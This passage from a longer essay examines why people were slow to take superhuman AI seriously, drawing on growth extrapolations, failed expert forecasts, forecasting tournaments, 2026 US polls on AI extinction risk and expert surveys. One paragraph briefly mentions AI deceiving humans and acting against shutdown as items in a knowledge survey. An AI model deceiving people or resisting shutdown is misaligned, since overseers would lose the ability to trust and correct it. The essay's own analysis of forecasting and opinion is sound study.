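The 6.3 years in the last row is the doubling time that industry would reach by itself in Hanson's model. When he wrote, the world economy was doubling only about every 15 years. In the model, growth was slower because the change from farming to industry is gradual and was still under way.

The farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 140 times as fast as the farming economy. If a new kind of economy sped up growth by a similar factor, output would double roughly every two weeks. A 15-year doubling time would have sounded as ridiculous to a farmer in 1500 as two weeks does now, and nothing in his own memory or his grandfather's would have given him reason to expect it.

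That is a good argument against assuming that the future will resemble the recent past, but a much weaker one for expecting superhuman AI, since stagnation or collapse would also break the pattern. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim about lifetimes. Someone born in 1895 could have watched both the first aeroplanes and the Moon landing, so a person judging by that lifetime should have been open to even radical predictions about machines. To explain the neglect of superhuman AI in the 1970s, we would have to suppose that people judged by a shorter period, such as the previous decade or two.

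### How much the growth data can support

One can turn Karnofsky's second chart into a forecast by supposing that growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model of this kind to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. If we leave out the random shocks and the allowance for depreciation, the model is

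$$\frac{dy}{dt} = s\,y^{1+B},$$

where $y$ is world output and $s$ is a positive constant. This is the equation used earlier for self-improving machines, with $1+B$ in place of $\beta$, so any $B$ above zero sends output to infinity within a finite time. Roodman estimated $B$ at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

To see what that implies, note that each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.55} \approx 1.46$, so the next doubling takes only about 68% as long. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. The next doubling should therefore take about 13 years and the one after that about 9. All the doublings still to come, although there are infinitely many of them, would fit into

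$$\frac{13}{1-0.68} \approx 41 \text{ years.}$$

Roodman's full model puts the median date for infinite output even earlier, at 2047, probably because it implies the economy should already be growing faster than it is. He doesn't expect infinite output, which would break the laws of physics, but he takes the result as a hint that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. He names AI as the most plausible cause of a great acceleration.

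The trend of accelerating growth has two problems. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* points out that growth over the last half-century has fallen very far behind it, and nobody measured the ancient economy. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) found very little evidence that growth was accelerating steadily before the Industrial Revolution. An influential set of estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seems to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel thought that one large jump around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as steady acceleration.

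Roodman replied beneath a copy of Garfinkel's essay that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether $B$ equals 1, while any $B$ above zero leads to an explosion. The mathematical point is fair, but Roodman also accepted that the accelerations may have come in separate episodes, that these may all be over, and that the data are so poor that we may learn no more from elaborate statistics than from ordinary argument. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky called the fit to the past reasonable but ambiguous. He thought his conclusions would hold, with somewhat weaker support, if growth had come in separate modes.

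Hanson proposed that the economy has grown in separate modes (hunting, farming and industry), and he had only two or three transitions between them to extrapolate from. He asked when the industrial mode would end if it enlarged the economy as much as hunting or farming had, and got 1976 and 1996, which had both already passed. The final version of his paper says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

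Recent economic data may even favour people who expect tomorrow to resemble today. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, studied total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. Growth theory normally assumes that it rises by a constant percentage. They found strong evidence, across countries and periods, that it rises by a constant amount:

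$$A_{t+1} = A_t + b \quad \text{rather than} \quad A_{t+1} = (1+g)A_t.$$

A quantity that starts at 100 reaches 300 after a century if it grows by 2 a year, and 724 if it grows by 2% a year. Psychologists call the tendency to underestimate the second kind of growth exponential growth bias. But expecting the next decade to bring roughly as much progress as the last is a mistake only if progress is exponential. If Jones and colleagues are right, that expectation has worked well for productivity, and professional forecasters share it. Their data come from economies without superhuman machines, however, so they can't be used to determine how such machines would affect growth.

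Some long-range predictions have also failed badly. In 1960 the cybernetics researcher Heinz von Foerster and two of his students fitted an accelerating curve to 24 estimates of world population over the previous 2,000 years. They calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, which was von Foerster's birthday. The prediction was partly a joke, but Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports that their curve did better in the 1960s and 1970s than conventional projections, which were repeatedly too low. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that the curve stayed accurate until about 1993, and then birth rates fell and the population dropped below it.

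Von Foerster's extrapolation from 2,000 years of data predicted population better than the demographers did for about three decades, and then its results became absurd. The economist Javier Birchenall, whose essay on the episode appeared in *Science* in October 2026, thinks that von Foerster mistook the conditions of his own time for permanent ones. People who take the long view accuse everyone else of the same mistake. Birchenall adds that someone in 200 BC who extrapolated the growth of the preceding millennia would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

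### Dismissals that turned out wrong

A more familiar form of the historical argument consists of stories about experts who said something couldn't be done. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". *The Times* reported the remark the next day. The physicist Leo Szilard read the report in London and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's team produced one in December 1942.

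In an editorial called "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly", the *New York Times* guessed that mathematicians and mechanics might develop a working flying machine in one to ten million years. The editorial appeared on 9 October 1903, ten weeks before the Wright brothers' first powered flight.

Neither story supports the claim about lifetimes very well. Rutherford knew as much about atoms as anyone alive. He was reasoning from the methods then available, and he was right that they used far more energy than they released. The *New York Times* reached its absurd figure by comparing engineers with evolution, which took a very long time to give birds wings, so if anything its writer was thinking on too long a timescale.

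*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a more recent underestimate by Theodore Modis, a forecaster who had spent his career on the history of technology. In 2005 he fitted a curve to the spread of the internet and expected the share of users to settle at around 72%. About 92% of Americans now use it. Modis had warned that his figure was only notional. He also believed that he had fitted more curves of this type than anyone in history, so ignorance of past trends is unlikely to explain his error.

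The objection to Yudkowsky's cases of Wright and Fermi applies to these stories too. Suppose that experts dismiss 100 proposed technologies and are wrong about 5. People retell those 5 mistakes for a century because they find an eminent person's error entertaining, but nobody retells the 95 correct dismissals. A reader who knows only the famous cases will think that experts are always wrong when they dismiss a technology, although in this example they were right 95% of the time.

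This is a selection effect, and it remains strong even if people remember a few of the correct dismissals. Let $w$ be the share of dismissals that are wrong, $m_w$ the chance that people remember a wrong one, and $m_r$ the chance that they remember a right one. Then the share of remembered dismissals that are wrong is

$$\frac{w\,m_w}{w\,m_w + (1-w)\,m_r}.$$

With $w = 0.05$, $m_w = 1$ and $m_r = 0.01$, this comes to 84%. The famous cases are therefore almost no evidence about whether the 101st dismissal is right. From the full list, we could infer that it is probably right, with about a 5% chance of error if it resembles the others.

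Chalmers's case for having some people study superhuman AI would hold even if there were only a 5% chance that the sceptics were wrong. But that case depends on how much is at stake, so someone could accept it without believing that past sceptics had a bad record.

### Promises that failed

For a long time, the history of AI gave people good reasons to be sceptical. In February 1946 the US Army showed the press its new computer, ENIAC, which did arithmetic very fast, and reporters called it an electronic brain. That November the mathematician Douglas Hartree, who had worked with ENIAC, wrote to *The Times* to object to the name. He said, correctly, that such machines could not think for themselves and that their designers and operators had to do all the thinking beforehand.

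In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. That summer the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected its perceptron, an early neural network, to lead to a machine that could walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

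Funders eventually lost patience. A committee advising the US government reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and most of its funding disappeared. In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a report by the mathematician James Lighthill, who found that no part of AI had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. British support shrank to a few universities, and American military funders cut back as well. Investment recovered in the 1980s but fell again at the end of the decade, when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed.

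Bostrom blamed these failures on weak hardware. Whatever the cause, an official who remembered them in 1990 would have doubted the next promise because of them. The claim about lifetimes does not fit such a person well, because AI researchers had repeatedly been wrong about the dates within his own lifetime.

Still, most of the failed predictions were wrong about when something would happen, which doesn't show that it never would. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, almost thirty years after Simon and Newell's deadline. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, wrote that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. His thirty years ended in 2023, but 2030 has not yet passed. People also retell failed promises selectively, as they do failed dismissals. Simon's twenty-year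 prediction is famous because it is funny, while sober forecasts from the 1960s that came true are rarely retold.

### Forecasts with scores

To avoid the filter, somebody has to collect predictions before the outcomes are known and then score all of them. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this for AI. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on a tournament held between June and October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on a particular risk, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 questions were known.

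Four of the questions were about AI. Three of these concerned scores on standard tests: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth was about when an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems did so in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the actual outcomes.

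| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so more. One event happening after a forecaster gave it a 10% chance doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, since one in ten such events should happen. If the four questions had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of this set of results. But they weren't independent, because language models improved faster than expected, which raised all the scores together. The forecasts in the table are therefore closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones, made by people with a good record and reason to be careful.

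The rest of the tournament makes the claim about lifetimes less convincing as an explanation for why careful people expected the recent pace to continue and missed a sudden acceleration. The same participants expected too much of green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. If a short historical perspective made people underestimate technological change in general, the participants should have underestimated progress in these technologies too.

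The tournament also shows why people rely on the recent past. The institute compared participants with two simple rules, predicting no change and extending current trends. Across all the resolved questions, individual superforecasters and experts beat neither rule. The median of everyone's forecasts did better than individuals, and perhaps slightly better than predicting no change, but not better than extending the trend. The institute notes that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which favours simple rules. Most questions in ordinary life are probably similar, so someone who expects next year to resemble this year will usually be right, but will be badly wrong about the rare thing that grows rapidly.

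Experts put more than twice as much probability as superforecasters on the AI results, so knowing the field seems to have helped. This gives some support to the explanation based on unfamiliarity with the technology. But even the experts gave the Olympiad result less than a 10% chance, and across all the questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate.

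The institute found that the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. The underestimates of AI's test scores should make us doubt anyone who was confident in 2022 that AI would improve slowly, but we can't use them to tell whose views on superhuman AI to trust.

### Opposite lessons from the same history

Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, divide writers on the future of AI into "transformationalists", who think that AI matching or surpassing humans is coming and will transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They argue that informed people fall into different camps because they disagree on three questions that knowledge of today's systems can't settle: whether an intelligence can be non-biological and whether we could recognise it, over what span of time it makes sense to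 predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up, continue steadily or stall.

The long quarrel between Theodore Modis and the inventor Ray Kurzweil shows that people who know the same history can draw different predictions from it. Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicts that human and artificial intelligence will merge in the mid-2040s, and much of its data came from Modis. Kurzweil saw an exponential trend in the data, while Modis saw the middle of an S-curve, which rises slowly, then fast, and then levels off.

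A little algebra shows how this can happen. The usual S-curve is

$$y = \frac{K}{1+e^{-rt}},$$

where $K$ is the ceiling and $t$ is the time before or after the midpoint. Well before the midpoint it is almost the same as the exponential $Ke^{rt}$. When the S-curve has reached a fraction $f$ of its ceiling, the exponential is higher by a factor of $1/(1-f)$. At a tenth of the ceiling, the gap is only 11%, which could easily disappear among the errors in long-run data. By the time the curves are far enough apart to tell which is right, the forecast is much less useful.

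Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but he thinks a new one takes over each time, so the overall trend stays exponential. He says that he and Modis differ only about how long the levelling off will take. Fisher and Severini criticise both men for treating a curve as a law of nature. They recall that the historian Henry Adams, who took a very long view of history, extrapolated from the growth of coal output more than a century ago and wrongly predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

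Some sceptics deliberately avoid long-range forecasts. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his forecast of AI's economic effects to ten years because he distrusts longer ones, and the philosopher Margaret Boden took a similar view of long-range prediction. This caution reflects a judgement about how far ahead anyone can see, though it can look like a failure to think beyond the present. The history of forecasting gives that judgement a good deal of support, but nobody can use a ten-year forecast to warn of something that will take fifteen years.

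Researchers also disagree about which way the evidence points. Fisher and Severini cite a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years, so keeping progress at the same rate takes twice as many researchers every 13 years. To a sceptic this suggests stagnation. Roodman answers that growth can accelerate even while returns to research fall, as long as a larger economy puts enough extra people and capital into research. Both can be right about the past and still expect different things once machines do part of the research.

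Fisher and Severini argue that anyone who expects superhuman AI must defend the belief that technology will keep progressing exponentially, and they conclude that transformationalists have a heavy burden of proof. This seems to go too far. The reply to Thorstad applies here too, since slower progress might only delay superhuman AI. Their argument works against people who call a transformation inevitable or imminent, but it is much weaker against someone who gives it a moderate chance this century.

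They also provide some evidence for the ignorance explanation. They argue that the humanities and social sciences long showed little interest in technological change over very long periods, and left the subject to enthusiasts who developed their own methods and vocabulary without academic criticism. A historian who had never studied growth over ten thousand years couldn't have rejected Hanson's interpretation of it. This fits Bostrom's complaint that no discipline was responsible for the future, although it suggests that academics lacked interest in the long run more than they misunderstood it.

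Among people who have thought about superhuman AI, disagreement about history explains slow engagement much more than ignorance of history does. Kurzweil and Modis drew opposite conclusions from shared data, as Garfinkel and Roodman did from the same poor estimates of ancient growth, and the tournament's forecasters made errors in both directions. But Fisher and Severini chose prominent writers, so their examples don't show how many members of the public have never considered the long run. Ignorance may well matter more among the public. Even so, it isn't obvious whether learning more history would make people take superhuman AI more seriously. Learning about Hanson's growth modes might do so, while learning about the Lighthill report might have the opposite effect.

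## What polls of the public show

Few members of the public have published forecasts or argued about growth curves, so polls are the best record of what they think. Pollsters rarely asked about superhuman AI before the late 2010s, so polls can't show what people believed during the decades when universities and governments ignored the subject. Later polls can show whether people were still slow to engage once asked, and whether they lagged in awareness, belief, priority or action.

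The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 US adults in 2018 and published the results in 2019. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that by 2028 machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person, which suggests that the public did not consider the idea absurd.

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, Rethink Priorities asked US adults to pick the most likely cause of human extinction. It estimated that 42% would choose nuclear war, 8% pandemics and only 4% AI. About 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, while 31% expected more harm. Yet in another 2023 poll, for an advocacy group called the AI Policy Institute, 76% of voters agreed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. These results are compatible, because someone can agree that AI "could eventually" be a threat while fearing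 nuclear war more.

### Three polls from the autumn of 2026

The same difficulty arose again on a larger scale in September 2026, when a researcher at the AI company Anthropic publicly resigned over the danger of extinction and the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. Within a month, three US polls had produced very different estimates of how many people were alarmed.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a poll that the research firm Public First conducted for the news site Politico, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), this included 17% who said AI would almost certainly do so, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. A poll by ABC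 News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos asked about several possible consequences of AI's growth, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Answers in the headline figure | Headline figure | Strongest answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Very concerned (38%), somewhat concerned (35%) | 73% | 38% |
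| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults, online | Almost certain (17%), significant risk (20%), moderate risk (26%) | 63% | 37% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults, from a panel that Ipsos recruits by random sampling | High risk (33%) | 33% | 33% |

Chance can't explain much of the gap. Quinnipiac's margin of error was 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*, and ABC's was 2 points. The margin for the difference between two independent polls is

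$$\sqrt{3.5^2 + 2^2} \approx 4 \text{ points},$$

or about 4.5 if ABC put this question to only half its sample, as it did with several others. The gap is 40 points.

Most of the 40-point gap between the Quinnipiac and ABC polls disappears if we count only the strongest answers. Thirty-five of those points are people who told Quinnipiac that they were "somewhat" concerned, and ABC's figure leaves out views of that strength. If the nurse from the radio interview is somewhat concerned and thinks the risk is moderate, she could give the same opinion in all three polls and count as alarmed in Quinnipiac's and Politico's but not in ABC's.

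Being very concerned about extinction is also different from thinking the risk is high. A father who puts the chance of extinction at one in twenty may well be very concerned, because it would kill his children, and still not call that a high risk. So the 38% who were very concerned and the 33% who saw a high risk needn't be the same kind of people, and the figures may be close partly by chance.

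ABC's respondents also judged extinction alongside more familiar dangers. In that poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% that economic inequality would grow. Extinction may have seemed unlikely next to hacking, which had been in the news all summer, to people who would have worried about it more if asked about it alone.

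These polls do not measure the effect of wording exactly. That would require asking random halves of one sample the different questions on the same days. Some people may really have calmed down before ABC's interviews, which came after President Trump had called the warnings a hoax and announced that technology leaders had signed an agreement to police themselves. But it is hard to believe that 40% of the country did so in two weeks.

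Other polls suggest how much the answer scale can affect the results. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) reports that 69% of US adults were concerned about AI dominating humans. Respondents could answer that they were extremely (21%), very (20%), somewhat (28%) or not at all concerned (25%), or that they didn't know the topic (5%). Anyone slightly doubtful about the danger had to choose between "somewhat" and "not at all". Quinnipiac offered a milder negative answer, which 14% of its respondents chose.

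Answers also depend on the verb in the question. In March 2026, 41% of respondents told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned that a technology *will* cause the end of the human race. On a similar scale, 73% were concerned when Quinnipiac asked whether AI *could potentially* threaten survival. But YouGov also didn't name AI, and it asked six months before the September warnings, so we can't tell how much of the difference the verb made.

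Answers to policy questions also depend on the options offered, so advocates and opponents of a pause could each cite a reputable poll from the same month. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, including slowing down. In that poll, 47% wanted to slow down, and only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety.

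### What people fear, and whether they expect superhuman AI

Even the 73% may not be thinking of superhuman AI. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents doing so. Someone who imagines terrorists using a chatbot to help design a virus can be very concerned about human survival without believing that machines will ever outthink people.

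In a survey of 1,770 US adults that YouGov ran for Yahoo in late October 2025, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI will continue to improve but "will never surpass human intelligence" (reported in Android Central, 2025). If we take that at face value, the public was slow to believe that superhuman AI would come, and was much more doubtful than Zhang and Dafoe's respondents had been seven years earlier.

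There are two reasons not to take it quite at face value. The statement joins two claims, and a person who is sure that AI will continue to improve may agree because of the first half. And according to the article's headline, most people in the same survey thought that AI would destroy humanity one day. If 61% call one statement likely and more than 50% call the other likely, then at least

$$61 + 50 - 100 = 11\%$$

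of the sample called both likely. That isn't strictly a contradiction, since a fairly stupid machine could destroy humanity if it controlled enough weapons. But it suggests that some respondents were reacting to each statement as it came, with no settled picture of the future behind their answers.

### Worried, but about other things first

Many more people worry about AI than rank it among the most important issues, and this gap is much larger than any that question wording produces. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a survey in which the magazine *The Argument* asked the same 3,008 registered US voters about both, from 29 May to 3 June 2026. While 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% put AI among their two most important issues, and 25% called extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

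These figures allow a further calculation. If 27% expected extinction and 25% did so without ranking AI highly, about 2% did both. So the share who put AI in their top two was

$$\frac{2}{27} \approx 7\%$$

among voters who thought AI likely to end humanity, and

$$\frac{6-2}{100-27} \approx 5\%$$

among everyone else. The published figures are rounded, so the true difference could be nothing at all or as much as five points. Either way, at least nine in ten of the people who expected AI to wipe out humanity named two other issues as more important. If belief led to priority in any simple way, the two groups would be far apart.

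Questions that let voters answer in their own words give a similar result. In July 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 2,779 registered US voters which one issue they would most like to hear their candidates for Congress talk about. Economic issues came first with 29%, followed by government ethics and reform (9%), immigration (7%), healthcare (5%), and foreign policy and Trump (4% each). Pew listed every answer that at least 4% of voters gave, and AI wasn't among them.

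Pew asked before the alarm of September, which might have changed the order of people's concerns, but the order doesn't seem to have changed much by the election on 3 November. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That leaves about three in ten for all other issues, including immigration, healthcare and the war with Iran.

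Far more people call AI important when a poll doesn't ask them to choose among issues. About eight in ten adults told the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. About as many wanted the government to protect workers, and most also called the environment and economic growth highly important.

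AI did affect the midterm vote, through the issue of data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes exit polls in which over half of voters called AI data centres a major factor, though not the most important one, and large majorities opposed having one built in their community. In CBS's polling earlier in the year, people's doubts stemmed from the effects they expected on the environment and local resources. Voters were engaging with AI, and some were acting on their concerns, but a person can vote against a nearby data centre because of its noise without having thought about superintelligence.

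Jain argues that people can expect extinction and still vote on grocery prices because the danger stays theoretical until they see AI's effects in their own lives, and that opinion could move quickly once they do. The data centre example fits this explanation from more pressing worries well, but distrust of both parties could also explain the voting. In the ABC poll, 49% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI. A voter who thinks both parties are useless on AI has good reason to choose between them on another issue, even if AI frightens her.

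Helplessness could have the same effect. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He mentioned the film *The Terminator*, in which machines try to exterminate humanity, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He had heard of the danger and didn't dismiss it, and it isn't obvious that more information about AI would have made him feel less helpless.

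### Whether people who know more worry more

If unfamiliarity with the field keeps people calm, those who know more about AI should be more concerned. The evidence from within the public is thin and mostly shows small differences. In YouGov's March survey, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned about a technology ending the human race, compared with 41% of all adults. About 6% of the technology workers were on neither side, compared with 14% of the public, so experience of the industry seems to go with firmer opinions more than with different ones. However, the industry also employs many people in non-technical jobs such as accounting, and many of its workers know no more about neural networks than anyone else.

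The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, tested what US adults knew about AI and sorted them into high, moderate and low knowledge groups. Majorities of the whole sample thought the risks of expert-level and superhuman AI were a good reason not to develop it, and people with high scores were even more likely to think so.

That result is not clear support for the unfamiliarity explanation, because the test measured familiarity with the case for AI risk more than technical familiarity. It included AI's ability to deceive humans, which just under half of adults assessed accurately, and its ability to take action against being shut down, which even fewer did. These are the facts that people who worry about AI cite most often. A person is likely to know them from reading warnings about AI, and an engineer who has read none could do badly. The result also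 can't show whether the knowledge came before the worry.

People can be concerned about AI even if they feel they know little about it. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked people in March 2026 how much they felt they knew about AI, 34% answered "just some" and 19% "hardly anything". If those shares still held in September, when 73% were concerned about human survival, then at least 26% of adults were concerned despite feeling they knew little.

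Use of AI is easier to measure than knowledge of it, but its relation to opinion is also unclear. In the summer of 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 34% of people aged 65 or over never used AI, compared with 15% of those under 30. Yet younger people were more negative about it. In the ABC poll, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, against 53% of those aged 40 or more, and the Associated Press found more concern about the speed of development among people under 30 than among those over 60. This doesn't show that using AI makes people dislike it, since the young also have the most working years ahead of them and may fear for their jobs. Navigator Research found that both users and non-users wanted more regulation.

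### Party and country

Democrats are more alarmed than Republicans, but the size of the difference depends on the question. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In Politico's poll, which grouped people by their 2024 vote, 72% of those on the left and 61% of those on the right saw at least a moderate risk. On each side, 17% thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

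Trump's attacks on the warnings may have widened the gap between the parties, because people often take their view of an unfamiliar subject from politicians they trust. But the attacks can't be the whole cause. In March, well before he was arguing with the heads of AI companies about a slowdown, YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about technology ending humanity. In the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, Republicans had been slightly more concerned than Democrats.

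Politico also commissioned polls in Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report, gives the results. More than half of adults in every country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and the share was close to two thirds in the United States, France, Britain and Canada. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain. Such small differences suggest that the concern does not stem from anything peculiar to American politics or religion. But these are all rich Western countries where people had followed much the same news that month, so we cannot infer opinion in China or India from the results.

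### How firmly people hold these views

A poll answer may reflect an opinion the respondent has held for years or one formed on the spot. One way to tell is to make it easy for respondents to say they have no opinion. In ABC's poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, which leaves hardly anyone undecided. Three weeks earlier, Reuters and Ipsos had asked 1,277 adults a similar question. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one. The other half weren't sure or didn't answer.

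Reuters asked a slightly different question, about AI's present impact, which may explain some of the uncertainty. Even so, a large share of the 99% who gave ABC an opinion probably lean one way when pressed and would otherwise say nothing. There is no comparable check on Quinnipiac's 73% or Politico's 63%.

Another test is whether people bring the subject up themselves. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked a US sample to name causes of human extinction, only 24% mentioned AI. Few people who had been worrying about AI the week before would have failed to mention it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. But people overstate how closely they follow the news, and a month of headlines gives them little time to think about the subject.

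The most extreme answers are perhaps the hardest to interpret. If 17% of US adults sincerely believed that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, that would be more than 40 million people, and one would expect a very large protest movement. Some respondents may expect the end to come centuries from now. Some may have been expressing dislike of AI companies, or clicking through an online survey to finish it. Others may mean what they said and, like Theusch, see nothing they could do. To tell these groups apart, a pollster would have to ask respondents for a date and a probability, ask what they had done about the threat, and question the same people again some months later to see whether their answers had changed.

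## What surveys of experts show

Comparing the public with people who work on AI covers a much wider range of knowledge than any poll of the public alone. It also helps separate two versions of the unfamiliarity explanation, one in which outsiders don't know the technology and another in which AI researchers know it but have never encountered the arguments about its risks.

### Experts and the public compared

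In general surveys, AI experts worry less about AI than the public does, which is evidence against the idea that technical ignorance causes indifference. In 2025, Pew found that 56% of AI experts but only 17% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) found the same thing in Germany with more detailed questions. The study surveyed 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public. Each person rated how likely, risky, beneficial, and good or bad overall they thought 15 scenarios were, drawn at random from a list of 71 that ranged from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". The experts rated the scenarios as more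 likely, less risky, more beneficial and better overall than the public did. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit in their overall judgement.

So the experts expected more from AI and feared it less. Their higher expectations give some support to the unfamiliarity explanation, because they suggest that outsiders underestimate what AI will be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a clearer example. In spring 2026 the institute asked when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

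Yet the same three groups almost agreed about the near future. AI could then manage tasks of about an hour and a half, and the median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The public's forecast amounts to one doubling in about eight months. To get from 3 hours to 8 takes only

$$\log_2(8/3) \approx 1.4$$

more doublings, which at the same pace would be complete around the end of 2027. That is about ten years before the public's own median date. Either people expected progress to slow down abruptly, or they didn't work out where their short-term forecast led. The experts' answers have the same gap, but it is much smaller: their pace would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, and they said 2030. (The medians for the two questions needn't come from the same people, so this is only a rough check.)

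However, the public doesn't always expect slower progress than experts do. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, the median respondent gave a 54% chance that machines would outperform the typical person at almost all economically relevant work by 2028. AI researchers surveyed two years earlier gave a similar milestone a 50% chance by 2061. The researchers' milestone was harder, since it required machines to beat people at every task, but that can hardly explain a gap of three decades.

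Experts' calm about AI may not come from what they know about it. People who like a technology are more likely to make a career of it, and their income then depends on it. Whether experts worry more or less than the public also varies by field. In their review of earlier research, Brauner and colleagues note that health experts take smoking and obesity more seriously than the public does, while nanotechnology experts saw less risk in their field than laypeople did. The studies they cite on AI knowledge among non-experts had mixed results. One found that people who knew more about ChatGPT thought AI was riskier, while others linked familiarity with greater trust.

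Experts who are optimistic about AI in general can still worry a good deal about superhuman AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that 68.3% of AI researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all the researchers, still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Such researchers could have counted among the 56% in Pew's survey.

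### What AI researchers have forecast since 2016

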